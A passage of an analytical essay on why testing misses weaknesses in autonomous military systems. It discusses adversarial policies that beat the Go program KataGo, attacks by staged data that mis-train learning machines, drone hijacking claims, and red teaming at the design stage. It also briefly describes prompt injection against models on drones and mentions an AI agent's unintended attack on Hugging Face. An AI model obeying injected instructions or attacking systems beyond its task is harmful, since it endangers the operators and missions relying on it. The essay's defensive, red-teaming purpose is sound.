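An enemy violates the random sampling condition because he chooses the situations the boat faces. Suppose the boat's perception model fails to detect any hull with one particular pattern, and one vessel in ten million carries that pattern by chance. If the boat meets 100 vessels on each of its 300 test sorties, the testers see 30,000 vessels and have about a 0.3% chance of meeting the pattern even once. An enemy who knows the pattern paints it on every raiding craft, and the boat misses nearly all of them. Random testing can therefore measure the failure rate in ordinary traffic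 correctly without predicting the rate against an attacker, who needs only one failure that he can find and reproduce.

The bound offers some protection against an enemy who attacks blindly. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, he will need 10,000 attempts on average, and he may lose a boat each time. But an attacker who can see how close each attempt came to succeeding will usually need far fewer, and one who has captured a boat can test attacks on it unobserved.

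### Connections, uses and enemies that change

When engineers add parts to a system, the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. Among m modules there are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so adding a ninth module to a system of eight raises the number of pairs to check from 28 to 36. Not every pair exchanges data, and good design keeps many of them separate. But some faults appear only when three or more modules interact, and the ninth module raises the number of possible groups of two or more from 247 to 502. The same arithmetic applies when a navy links boats to one another or to an ally's network.

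The Defense Science Board recommended modular software that engineers can upgrade without retesting the whole system, which is inconsistent with its warning about new capabilities. Modularity does reduce the testing needed, because replacing one of nine modules directly affects only eight of the 36 pairs. But false data can pass through several modules before it does any harm, so a new radar module could expose a flaw in a planner that nobody has changed. Testers can safely skip the other tests only if the boundaries between modules hold under attack, and somebody has to test that too. The board also noted that coordinated behaviour can emerge when many machines respond to similar stimuli, and that testers must ensure an enemy cannot induce it to gain an advantage.

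Troops also change how systems are used. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of crews who worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. A machine that learns in service can change without anyone deciding that it should. The guidebook describes a hypothetical autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then avoids brown surfaces, a change that might be barely noticeable until a mission crosses brown ground. Test results describe such a machine only as it was when tested, and the guidebook warns that continued learning can eventually overwrite nearly everything the machine learned in its original training.

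Testers who imitate an adversary have to guess at his behaviour. According to the guidebook, no realistic data exists on how enemies will act in future conflicts, and those enemies hide their plans and try to mislead American observers. An enemy who watches the fielded system has less to guess about. The board observed in 2016 that fielded autonomous systems did not yet face a motivated adversary trying to defeat them, so their service record up to then was weak evidence of how they would cope with one.

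### A lasting weakness in a superhuman Go program

The premises so far show how testers could miss a weakness, but not that a highly capable and heavily used system has one. Experiments on programs that play Go provide an example. Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. KataGo plays better when the search examines more positions before each move.

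In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but could not read the network's internal settings. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies, but learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

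The first adversary exploited the rule that two passes in a row end the game. It got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that played without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, they found a worse vulnerability. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of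 winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. People can also use its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and used it to beat a highly ranked online KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, the team's online collection. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo to practise and analyse games for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

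KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, but after further training the adversary won 47% of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and hardening the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original network might evaluate groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings. New or retrained adversaries beat all three defences.

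| Version attacked | Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 512 | 91%, with a new trick that needs no ring | Tseng and colleagues |
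| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on the two December attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Hardened KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42%, by the last attacker in the series | Tseng and colleagues |
| Hardened KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81%, by a fresh attacker | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

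The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The fresh attacker that won 81% of its games against the hardened program won only 4% once that program examined 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the protection did not carry over to the next variation, even when a human would see little difference between the two. These win rates are for versions from 2022 to 2024. Volunteers have continued to improve the program, and KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026.

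### From a board game to a weapon

A very good record in ordinary service is poor evidence that an autonomous weapon has no simple weakness, because even KataGo, a superhuman Go program, can have one. A Go program should be easier to defend than a patrol boat. Its attacker can only make legal moves, both players see the whole board, and KataGo trained from the start against an opponent that was trying to win. A patrol boat has to deal with fog, broken sensors and enemies who follow no rules.

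The attackers in these experiments also had advantages that a real enemy may lack. They could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the target, and losing used up only computing time. An enemy without a copy would have to develop the attack on a similar system and hope it also worked on the real target. In Go, the attack at first worked poorly on other programs. The ring adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against. Pelrine, who understood the attack and could adapt it, won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues also conceded that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

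A determined team with the right method might have found the ring weakness before KataGo's release, because the search needed only a copy of the program and a fraction of the compute used to train it. The original discovery shows that self-play and years of ordinary use missed the weakness. It does not show that every possible test would have missed it, and if anything it supports red teaming early. The later results are better evidence for the board's claim, because the defenders knew about the attack, trained against it for months, and still released versions that a new adversary could beat.

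*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports simulations that are a little closer to vehicles than Go is. Attackers and defenders revised their programs over eight generations. One contest tested self-driving software on a clear 60-metre route, and the other tested a humanoid robot walking three metres. New attacks defeated earlier defences, the defenders partly recovered, and some failures persisted. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers had begun to target the defence itself. Each machine had only one run, so the results illustrate adaptation but do not show how often it succeeds. Neither Go nor these simulations provide a basis for estimating how many weaknesses a particular weapon has.

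### Proving the software correct

Engineers can use formal verification to cover more situations than they could test individually. They state precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every input the statement covers. For a long time this worked only for programs too small to be useful. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, cite seL4 as a sign that this has changed. seL4 is the core of an operating system, is efficient enough for practical use, and has a proof that its code meets its specification.

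DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme from 2012 to 2017. A red team led by Draper Laboratories first attacked four vehicles running their original software and took over all four, spending a month on each. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's first manager, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that this was not a particularly significant effort. Developers then replaced the vehicles' code, and the red team, which had the source code and design documents, attacked again at the end of each phase. The developers used its findings to improve the next version.

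DARPA tried the new software first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. According to a magazine article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the red team had six weeks with the helicopter and more network access than a real attacker could expect, but it could not disrupt the flight. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to try to take over the quadcopter, and none succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

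Six weeks without a break-in would mean little alone, for much the same reason that 300 clean sorties mean little. The result is more informative when compared with the original vehicles. The attackers broke into each of those in a month or less, but failed this time despite having longer and being given generous access. The proofs also give a reason to expect that longer efforts of the same kind would fail.

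Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins said the team had proved that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", as quoted in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). Fisher was more careful, telling Big Think that the software came with proofs of certain desirable properties, that parts of it were functionally correct, and that certain kinds of bug were absent. Her account is more reliable, because a proof covers only the code and the properties that somebody wrote down.

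Formal verification would still leave a patrol boat open to several kinds of attack. Engineers could prove that the boat always returns to base after ten minutes without a radio link, but an enemy could then send it home by jamming the link for that long. They could prove that the navigation software handles every position message correctly, but not that the messages are true. The perception model is harder to verify because nobody has an exact definition of what a raiding craft looks like in a camera image. The Department of Defense's guidebook also cautions that formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world and can require too much computing for very large systems. The quadcopter at DEF CON was remotely controlled, so the contest tested defences against hijacking and provided little evidence about deceiving a machine that chooses its own actions.

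Proof can still remove whole classes of latent weakness from the code that receives commands, checks updates and keeps one module from interfering with another, where one successful attack could spread through a fleet. It can also be applied to existing systems. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes a way to "cyber-retrofit" them, much as builders strengthen old houses against earthquakes. In December 2023 DARPA judged the programme its most impactful from ten years earlier, according to *SMACCM*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, one of the research groups that took part.

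### Freezing the system or narrowing its use

If change introduces weaknesses, a navy could freeze the boat's software and stop it from learning once it passes its tests. This addresses premise 2 almost completely, and it lets engineers close the update channel, which is one of the most dangerous openings. The Defense Science Board accepted that a machine might carry out only its trained behaviour during a mission.

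But freezing the software does not remove latent weaknesses, and it gives the enemy a fixed target. The Go attackers trained against frozen copies, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might defend itself by updating while adversaries are still learning to exploit it. A boat with frozen software also keeps every flaw discovered after delivery, and its surroundings still change as other ships get new radios and the enemy gets new decoys. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the software between releases and keep a well-protected way to issue repairs, though premise 2 then applies again at every release.

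Narrowing the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a system was designed and tested to work, reduces the number of combinations to test. If the navy sends the boat out in only one kind of weather, the ten weather factors drop out, the 847 billion combinations shrink to about 14 million, and the simulator would finish in four hours instead of 27 years. Companies routinely narrow the envelope by arranging warehouses to suit their robots. The board pointed out that military missions often have to accept the environment as it is. It expected programs to buy tightly constrained systems to succeed more often, though the systems might be less useful.

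An enemy can force an autonomous boat to operate outside the conditions it was tested in by making smoke, jamming satellite signals or attacking when the weather turns. If the boat is designed to withdraw in untested conditions, the enemy can use the same methods to make it withdraw. Limiting the boat to a narrow range of conditions also doesn't guarantee that it is safe within them. Go has fixed rules and a standard board of 361 points, yet Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer program misjudged ring positions even on an 11 by 11 board.

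### Retesting after every change

Retesting after every update, new connection and new mission is the best answer to changes the owner makes, and it should let fewer introduced weaknesses reach the fleet unnoticed. But a boat that gets new software every week would need 15,600 clean sorties a year just to support the 1% bound for each version. Simulation and evidence from earlier versions can reduce that number only to the extent that the simulator is accurate and the change affects only what its engineers believe it affects.

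The owner also has to know that something has changed. A software release is easy to notice, but a new method of attack or a change to an ally's network may not be. An owner who retests only after their own updates will miss both.

The choice of tests matters as much as their frequency. Engineers usually repeat old tests to check that an update has not broken anything, but a new version can have new weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked against KataGo's latest version also worked against one from about a quarter of the way through its training, but did poorly against a still earlier one. Attacks that beat that early version failed against later ones. The May 2023 version of KataGo would have passed a retest limited to known attacks, since the old adversary won none of its 50 games. That retest would have missed the retrained adversary, which won almost half of its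 games.

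## How new attack surfaces appear after deployment

Unmanned systems have failed in exercises and in combat in ways that surprised their owners, and some of these failures show how weaknesses arise after deployment. Some cases were software faults with no enemy involved, and others are known only from one side's account. Because people were steering many of the vehicles, the cases are better evidence about communication links, sensors and crews than about machines that choose their own actions.

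### Updates, swapped modules and new links

An update can introduce a weakness even if the new code contains no mistake. Suppose engineers replace the planner on an autonomous patrol boat with one that can revise its speed commands five times a second instead of once. If the engine controller is designed to shut off the engine when it receives a rapid burst of commands, the boat can stop even though both modules are working as designed. An enemy who noticed this could stop the boat by sending small craft weaving across its bow, forcing the planner to revise its speed commands rapidly.

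Retraining a learned model can have similar side effects. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a "seesaw effect" in which fixing one problem often creates others. For example, when researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more. An enemy could provoke such a swerve. Still, owners can hardly stop updating their systems. The Defense Science Board considered rapid upgrades vital for keeping a military advantage.

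The best documented military examples of parts working badly together come from the US Navy's 2025 tests of drone boats off California. Reuters reported two accidents that August. A person with direct knowledge blamed both on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) draws on internal Navy documents to describe problems with Starlink, the satellite internet service that linked the boats to their operators. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* and TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* both summarise the Wall Street Journal's reporting on another failure.

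| When in 2025 | What happened | Reported cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Operators struggled to keep a solid connection to several boats and flying drones | Heavy data use with many vehicles on Starlink; also radio and network equipment from other firms | Jeans |
| May | During a launch of 30 boats, more than a dozen failed; boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews towed them in until the next morning | Unclear; the boats relied on Lattice, software made by Anduril | Law in Action; TechCrunch |
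| Weeks before the July collision | A drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water | Software failures and human error | Reuters |
| July | One boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck | Software failures and human error | Reuters |
| August | Two dozen boats lost their connection for almost an hour | Global Starlink outage | Jeans |

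None of these accounts describes an attack. The failures happened in tests, where faults should come to light, so they are weak evidence that weaknesses escape testing. They are more useful as a list of effects an enemy might try to cause. If a boat idles whenever it rejects its inputs, anyone who can send it bad inputs may be able to stop it. An outsider would first need access to the input channel, and nothing in the reports suggests that any outsider had it.

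The July collision shows how one failure can lead to another. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approached at high speed, hit a wave, rode over the foredeck of the stalled boat and appeared to continue on its course. An enemy who could stall one boat in a tight formation might therefore damage two. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to Reuters. If another firm's software replaces it, engineers will have to integrate it with the same boats and look for new mismatches.

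The Starlink trouble is a clearer example of a weakness that comes with growth. A boat that connects well when tested alone may lose its connection when twenty others share the network. Because the boats depend on one network, they can also all lose contact at once. Starlink's nearly 10,000 satellites make it hard to destroy, but the August outage showed that they can still fail together. The network's owner can also withdraw the service. Jeans recalls earlier reporting that Elon Musk unexpectedly cut off Ukrainian troops while they were trying to retake territory.

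Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Jeans that the benefits of such a cheap and widely available service outweigh the risk of an outage. That is reasonable for a boat that can keep operating for an hour without the network, but not for the boats in the August test, which sat in the water until the network came back.

### Learning from data that an enemy can shape

A machine that keeps learning in service can learn the wrong lesson from accurate data. The Defense Science Board noted that such a machine may adjust its estimates of how likely different situations are, and that an enemy might "mis-train" it by staging misleading circumstances. Unlike an attacker who poisons training data by changing the labels on pictures, this enemy needs no access to the data store.

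Suppose the patrol boat has logged 100 craft approaching the harbour at night, of which 10 were raiders. Another craft approaches, and its combination of speed and shape is three times as likely in a raider as in a harmless vessel. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is a raider are 10/90 × 3, or one to three, which is a probability of 25%. This is above the boat's 20% threshold, so it alerts its supervisor.

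Now suppose the enemy first sends 31 ordinary fishing boats past on different nights. The log then contains 10 raiders and 121 harmless craft. The odds that the same suspicious craft is a raider are now 10/121 × 3, a probability of just under 20%, so the boat raises no alarm. Every entry in the log is correct, so a search for false labels would find nothing. Engineers could keep the estimate from falling below a set minimum, but the boat would then raise more false alarms if raids really became rarer.

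The board observed that transferring data from one copy of a program to another can be useful, because learning software usually improves with more data. If ten boats with similar logs pool them, the enemy needs about 300 fishing boats instead of 31 to lower the estimate. But he can send all of them past whichever boat is easiest to reach, and the lowered estimate will spread to boats he has never approached.

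The enemy might also benefit from doing nothing. The Department of Defense warns that a learning system can lose its training for rare but important situations when its everyday work does not include them, so six quiet months could leave the boat worse at recognising a raid.

No enemy seems to have been publicly confirmed to have mis-trained a military machine in the field. Steckler writes that adversaries will have every incentive to distort American data collection, and that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data. This is evidence that adversaries are interested, but not that they have succeeded. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since the Department of Defense said in 2025 that learning during deployment was not yet widespread, and a poisoned model's mistakes can look like ordinary ones. A learning machine can be mis-trained from the day it enters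 service. Any wrong lesson it learns is an introduced weakness, which two boats that left the factory identical may not share.

### Capture and study of lost vehicles

Capturing a vehicle mostly helps an enemy find latent weaknesses, because they have time to study it. Capture can also introduce a new weakness if the vehicles share a secret. If every patrol boat uses the same cryptographic key to recognise genuine orders, an enemy who extracts the key from one boat can forge orders to the rest, which they could not do before. Giving each boat its own key would limit the damage.

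In the best-known capture, Iranian forces took possession of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone, near Kashmar in north-eastern Iran on 5 December 2011. President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American, and the United States asked for it back. How it came down is still disputed.

An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iran had exploited the weakness of GPS signals, using techniques it had developed by taking apart simpler American drones captured or shot down in earlier years. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the claim, the Iranians first triggered the drone's autopilot, then sent false position signals that made it land as if it were in friendly territory. A difference in terrain supposedly caused the damage on landing.

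A senior American official told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". The US Air Force said that it knew why the drone had crashed and that Iran's military had played no part, but it did not disclose the exact cause. Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version, since Iran could advertise its electronic warfare and the United States could avoid admitting that an enemy had defeated a secret aircraft. The engineer described a plausible attack, but that isn't evidence that it happened. If the story is true, the drone had a latent weakness in its navigation, and Iran learned how to exploit it from earlier captures.

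What Iran gained from the aircraft is also uncertain. It displayed what it called copies, but industry sources in USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* dismissed them as cheap mock-ups. Reverse engineering can work, as the United States showed by building and deploying LUCAS, a clone of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. Copying a drone is a different task from finding a way to defeat it, but both start with access to the machine.

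An enemy can also learn a lot about a system without capturing one. Russian and Ukrainian drones have both used Nvidia's Jetson processors, according to Steckler, so each side can buy and study part of the other's machine. Test records would be even more valuable. The Defense Science Board warned that simulation and field testing produce large databases that reveal a system's capabilities and must not reach an adversary. An enemy who stole the patrol boat's test results might quickly learn which weather and hull shapes confuse it.

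### Untested missions and the habits of crews

Moving a system to a new mission can expose it to an enemy its designers never considered. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous surveillance aircraft that depends on GPS. Its designers meant it for a minor conflict, but a commander needs it in a major one where the enemy blocks satellite signals. The aircraft's existing dependence on GPS becomes a vulnerability in the new mission.

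Commanders may have good reasons to take such risks. In another of the department's examples, troops urgently want a system that could save lives in an upcoming operation, but it has misbehaved several times and has not been tested in some of the expected conditions. The department leaves open whether they can ethically use it.

Some equipment has disappointed in the harder conditions of the war in Ukraine. TechCrunch reports that front-line soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. The cause may have been Russian jamming that the drones had not been tested against, or other faults that combat exposed. Steckler notes that American systems in general struggled early in the war, and that some firms did better after developing and testing directly on the battlefield.

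Incident databases do not always help to separate attacks from faults. *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, includes an explanation for one news article that describes the crashes as a possible source of future harm. The explanation for another article describes them as harm that has already happened, because drones were lost and operations disrupted. Counting such entries would therefore be a poor way to measure how often enemies exploit weaknesses.

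Crews also change a system through workarounds. Steckler reports that some units in Ukraine lowered the resolution of the pictures sent between drone and pilot to make the drone harder for the enemy to detect. This is sensible when a person watches the screen. But if someone later adds a recognition program trained on sharp pictures, it may perform much worse than its test results suggest, and crude camouflage might be enough to fool it. The program's engineers may not know that crews lowered the resolution.

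Growing trust can do similar damage even if the machine doesn't change. A supervisor who has watched the patrol boat behave well for months may start checking its reports less often or take charge of more boats. According to the Defense Science Board, it is well documented that people busy with another task cannot suddenly take over and diagnose a complex problem. An enemy could wait until the supervisor is busy, or stage a distraction elsewhere.

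Crews may notice weaknesses well before engineers hear of them. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, describes a long effort to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Units began leaving the Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. He blames a culture that rewarded persistence and reports of success, and a lack of channels for junior leaders to raise concerns. The Shadow's problems were mostly obsolescence and practical difficulties, not enemy attacks, but the same culture and lack of channels could leave a security weakness uncorrected.

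### Enemies that adapt

The interception of American drone video in Iraq, an often-cited example of an enemy exploiting an unmanned system, relied on an old, known weakness. Militants recorded live pictures from drones whose video link had no encryption, using programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* dates the discovery of the interceptions to December 2008, when US forces captured a militant whose laptop held video files. They found more on other laptops in July 2009. Pentagon officials confirmed the interceptions in December 2009 and said there was no evidence that the militants could control the drones.

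HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* reported that the military had known about the flaw for more than a decade. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) cited a Wall Street Journal account that the staff of the Joint Chiefs, the most senior US officers, discussed it in 2004 and 2005. The main worry was that a country such as Russia or China would intercept the video, alter it and feed it to American commanders. Officials assumed that insurgents could not exploit the flaw, and senior staff members dismissed the concerns.

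The staff already knew in 2004 that the drones' video was unencrypted, so a red team could have helped more by questioning their assumptions about the enemy than by reporting the flaw. It could perhaps have given a few people a small budget and asked what they could receive from the drones. The staff had assumed that the threat was a powerful state corrupting the video, but the danger came from militants who watched it. The case therefore supports red teaming, but not the Defense Science Board's particular argument about undiscovered attack surfaces.

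Designers can add encryption cheaply while a drone is still being designed, but this repair was slow because the system was already in wide use. Officials told HeraldNet that encrypting the video meant upgrading at least 600 unmanned vehicles and thousands of ground stations, and that they had started with the most threatened areas.

In Ukraine, both sides have had to adapt repeatedly. Most of their small drones depend on a human pilot, so jamming the radio link or the GPS signal is one of the main defences. Some units responded by connecting drone and pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which removes the radio link from the attack surface. Others added guidance software that, if the link fails, keeps the drone heading for the target the pilot had selected.

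AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which Steckler cites. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need six or seven drones for each arrival without the software, and one or two with it. These round figures look like estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial. They also measure only arrivals, and Steckler adds that the precision of the strikes remains low. Even so, the gap suggests that jamming had been stopping a large share of the drones.

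The new guidance makes jamming less useful but gives the enemy a reason to deceive the camera. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. Many of these tricks also fool people, but software can fail where a person would not. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A drone that switches to software control when it loses its link to the pilot therefore has a weakness that the earlier piloted version did not.

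An enemy can also create a weakness by building something new. In September 2026 Ukraine claimed the first destruction of one drone boat by another, in a machine-gun attack (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026, *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat*). If the claim is true, older drone boats now face an opponent that may not have existed when their owners tested them. Thin plating or a habit of steering straight might have mattered little before but may now be enough to lose the boat.

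### General-purpose models on drones and above them

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can handle many tasks they were not specifically trained for. That makes them attractive for drones that must cope with unfamiliar situations. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that such models cannot yet match human drone operators, and that the military will have to choose where to put the computer that runs them.

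A more capable model needs more memory and computing power, which require a heavier, more expensive chip that drains the battery faster. A small drone can carry a small model, which responds quickly but handles a narrower range of tasks. Steckler reports that even the best object-detection models for onboard devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. The drone can instead send what it sees to a larger model elsewhere, but it then depends on a link that an enemy can jam or exploit, and the reply may come too late for a fast-moving task.

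GovAI expects militaries to combine the two approaches. Sophisticated autonomy would first run on computers outside the drone and on a few large, expensive vehicles, while cheap, mass-produced drones would use simpler autonomy. Combining the approaches creates another weakness when control passes from one model to the other. If a drone falls back on its small model when the link fails, an enemy could jam the link and then show the drone a decoy that the large model would have recognised. Testing each model separately would not reveal how easily an enemy can force the switch.

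The choice may change in a few years. GovAI estimates that, if current trends in hardware and efficiency hold, models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. This estimate covers only what a drone can physically carry. The models will also have to become fast and reliable enough for combat.

A drone with a powerful model on board would depend less on a link, but losing it would be more damaging. An enemy who recovers the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can rehearse attacks on an exact copy, as the researchers did with the Go program KataGo. GovAI thinks American AI companies may refuse to let their models run in combat zones partly because of this risk. Military developers could instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the best of those come from China. An enemy would then have a copy before the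 drone entered service, and if that enemy were China, it might also have influenced the training. GovAI suggests that American companies consider building models for the military that run on limited hardware and giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions.

Unlike ordinary image recognisers, models that follow written instructions are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an enemy hides instructions in a document, message or picture that the model will read. As well as misleading the model about a vehicle's location, a false report might include an instruction to ignore other vehicles.

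General-purpose models are already used in the systems that help people choose targets. Steckler cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets processed by Maven, a US targeting system, from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. One team handling all 5,000 one at a time, around the clock, would have about 17 seconds for each. Many teams can share the work, but the faster the model supplies targets, the more tempted people are to approve them without checking them properly. That haste would benefit an enemy who planted false data, though Steckler does not report that anyone has done so.

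The US Army has a related worry that adversaries could attack its AI agents, programs that take actions as well as give answers. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that would watch the Army's networks and respond to intruders automatically. Drones and their control stations depend on such networks, though the agents would not steer the drones. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber work, said that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

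An agent needs broad access to be useful, and that access makes it worth attacking. If it can disconnect a computer that seems infected, an enemy might fake the signs of infection on a drone control station and let the agent cut it off. Like the patrol boat's return-to-base rule, the agent would then be a protective function that an enemy has learned to trigger. Someone who took over the agent could do more, because other systems would treat its commands as legitimate.

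The Army wants people to be able to adjust how confident an agent must be before it acts. It has also asked for a complete record of every action, an "undo" function and a master switch that can stop the more serious pending actions within seconds. Sok called an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face a "reality check" and noted that nobody had intended it. The attack shows that an agent can do harm without an enemy's involvement, but not how easily an enemy could take one over. The "undo" function should limit the damage in either case, provided someone notices in time. It could reconnect a drone control station in moments, but not bring back a drone that had crashed while the station was offline.

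## Red teaming at the concept and design stage

When a navy first considers an autonomous patrol boat, it has only a description of what the boat should do and perhaps some drawings. A red team has no software to break into or camera to dazzle yet, but it can attack the assumptions behind the boat, its requirements, the division of work between people and machine, and how the navy plans to fight with it.

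If the concept assumes a constant satellite link, the red team can ask what happens if an enemy jams it. The requirements might include a return-to-base rule, which is easiest to change before anyone has written code for it. If the navy wants one supervisor to check every alert from ten boats, the team can estimate how many false alerts would overwhelm that person. The enemy will also know when to come if the boats always change over at dawn.

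The Defense Science Board wanted red teaming to start this early because people can still drop or strengthen a weak concept. Fixing flaws later costs far more, as the US military found when it had to add encryption to hundreds of drones already in service.

The board planned to support this work with simulations that become more detailed each round. A rough model of the boat and its surroundings is enough to test the concept against gunfire and jamming and to look for vulnerabilities to subtler attacks, such as false sensor signals. As the design takes shape, engineers add detail to the model and the red team attacks again. People join the simulation, ideally soon after the concept stage, to work out tactics for the crew and the machine together. The plan depends on engineers keeping the model up to date, but the board had seen programmes build models to compare early options and then neglect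 them. A red team with an outdated model may report weaknesses that engineers have already fixed and miss new ones.

The board also wanted engineers to settle the basic division of work between human and machine at this stage. A poor division can be dangerous even without an enemy. In many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s, according to the board, the flight computer was working against what the crew was trying to do. For example, the crew might be trying to stay on the approach path while the computer was breaking off the landing.

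Engineers can look for such mismatches on paper. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the decisions of the person and the machine as two connected loops. They mark each point where information passes between the loops and ask what could go wrong there. In their hypothetical example, a program recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommendation is hard to understand in time, controllers may start to ignore the program or accept its advice without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues analyse failures and leave security for later work, but a red team could use the same diagram to ask who might cause these failures.

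### Threat modelling and the cyber tabletop

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out who might attack a system, what they would want, how they could reach it and what its owner should do about it. For the patrol boat, engineers might draw every flow of data between the boat, its supervisor and the outside world. Wherever an outsider could read, change or block a flow, the engineers ask what an enemy would gain. They then list the possible attacks and propose a defence for each.

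American military programmes divide much of this work among three documents, according to the *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The first, a criticality analysis, breaks the mission into tasks and identifies the parts that the most important tasks depend on. The second describes the attack surface, and the third assesses the threat. The department tells analysts to concentrate on what an enemy could do to the mission, because a particular enemy's intentions are hard to know.

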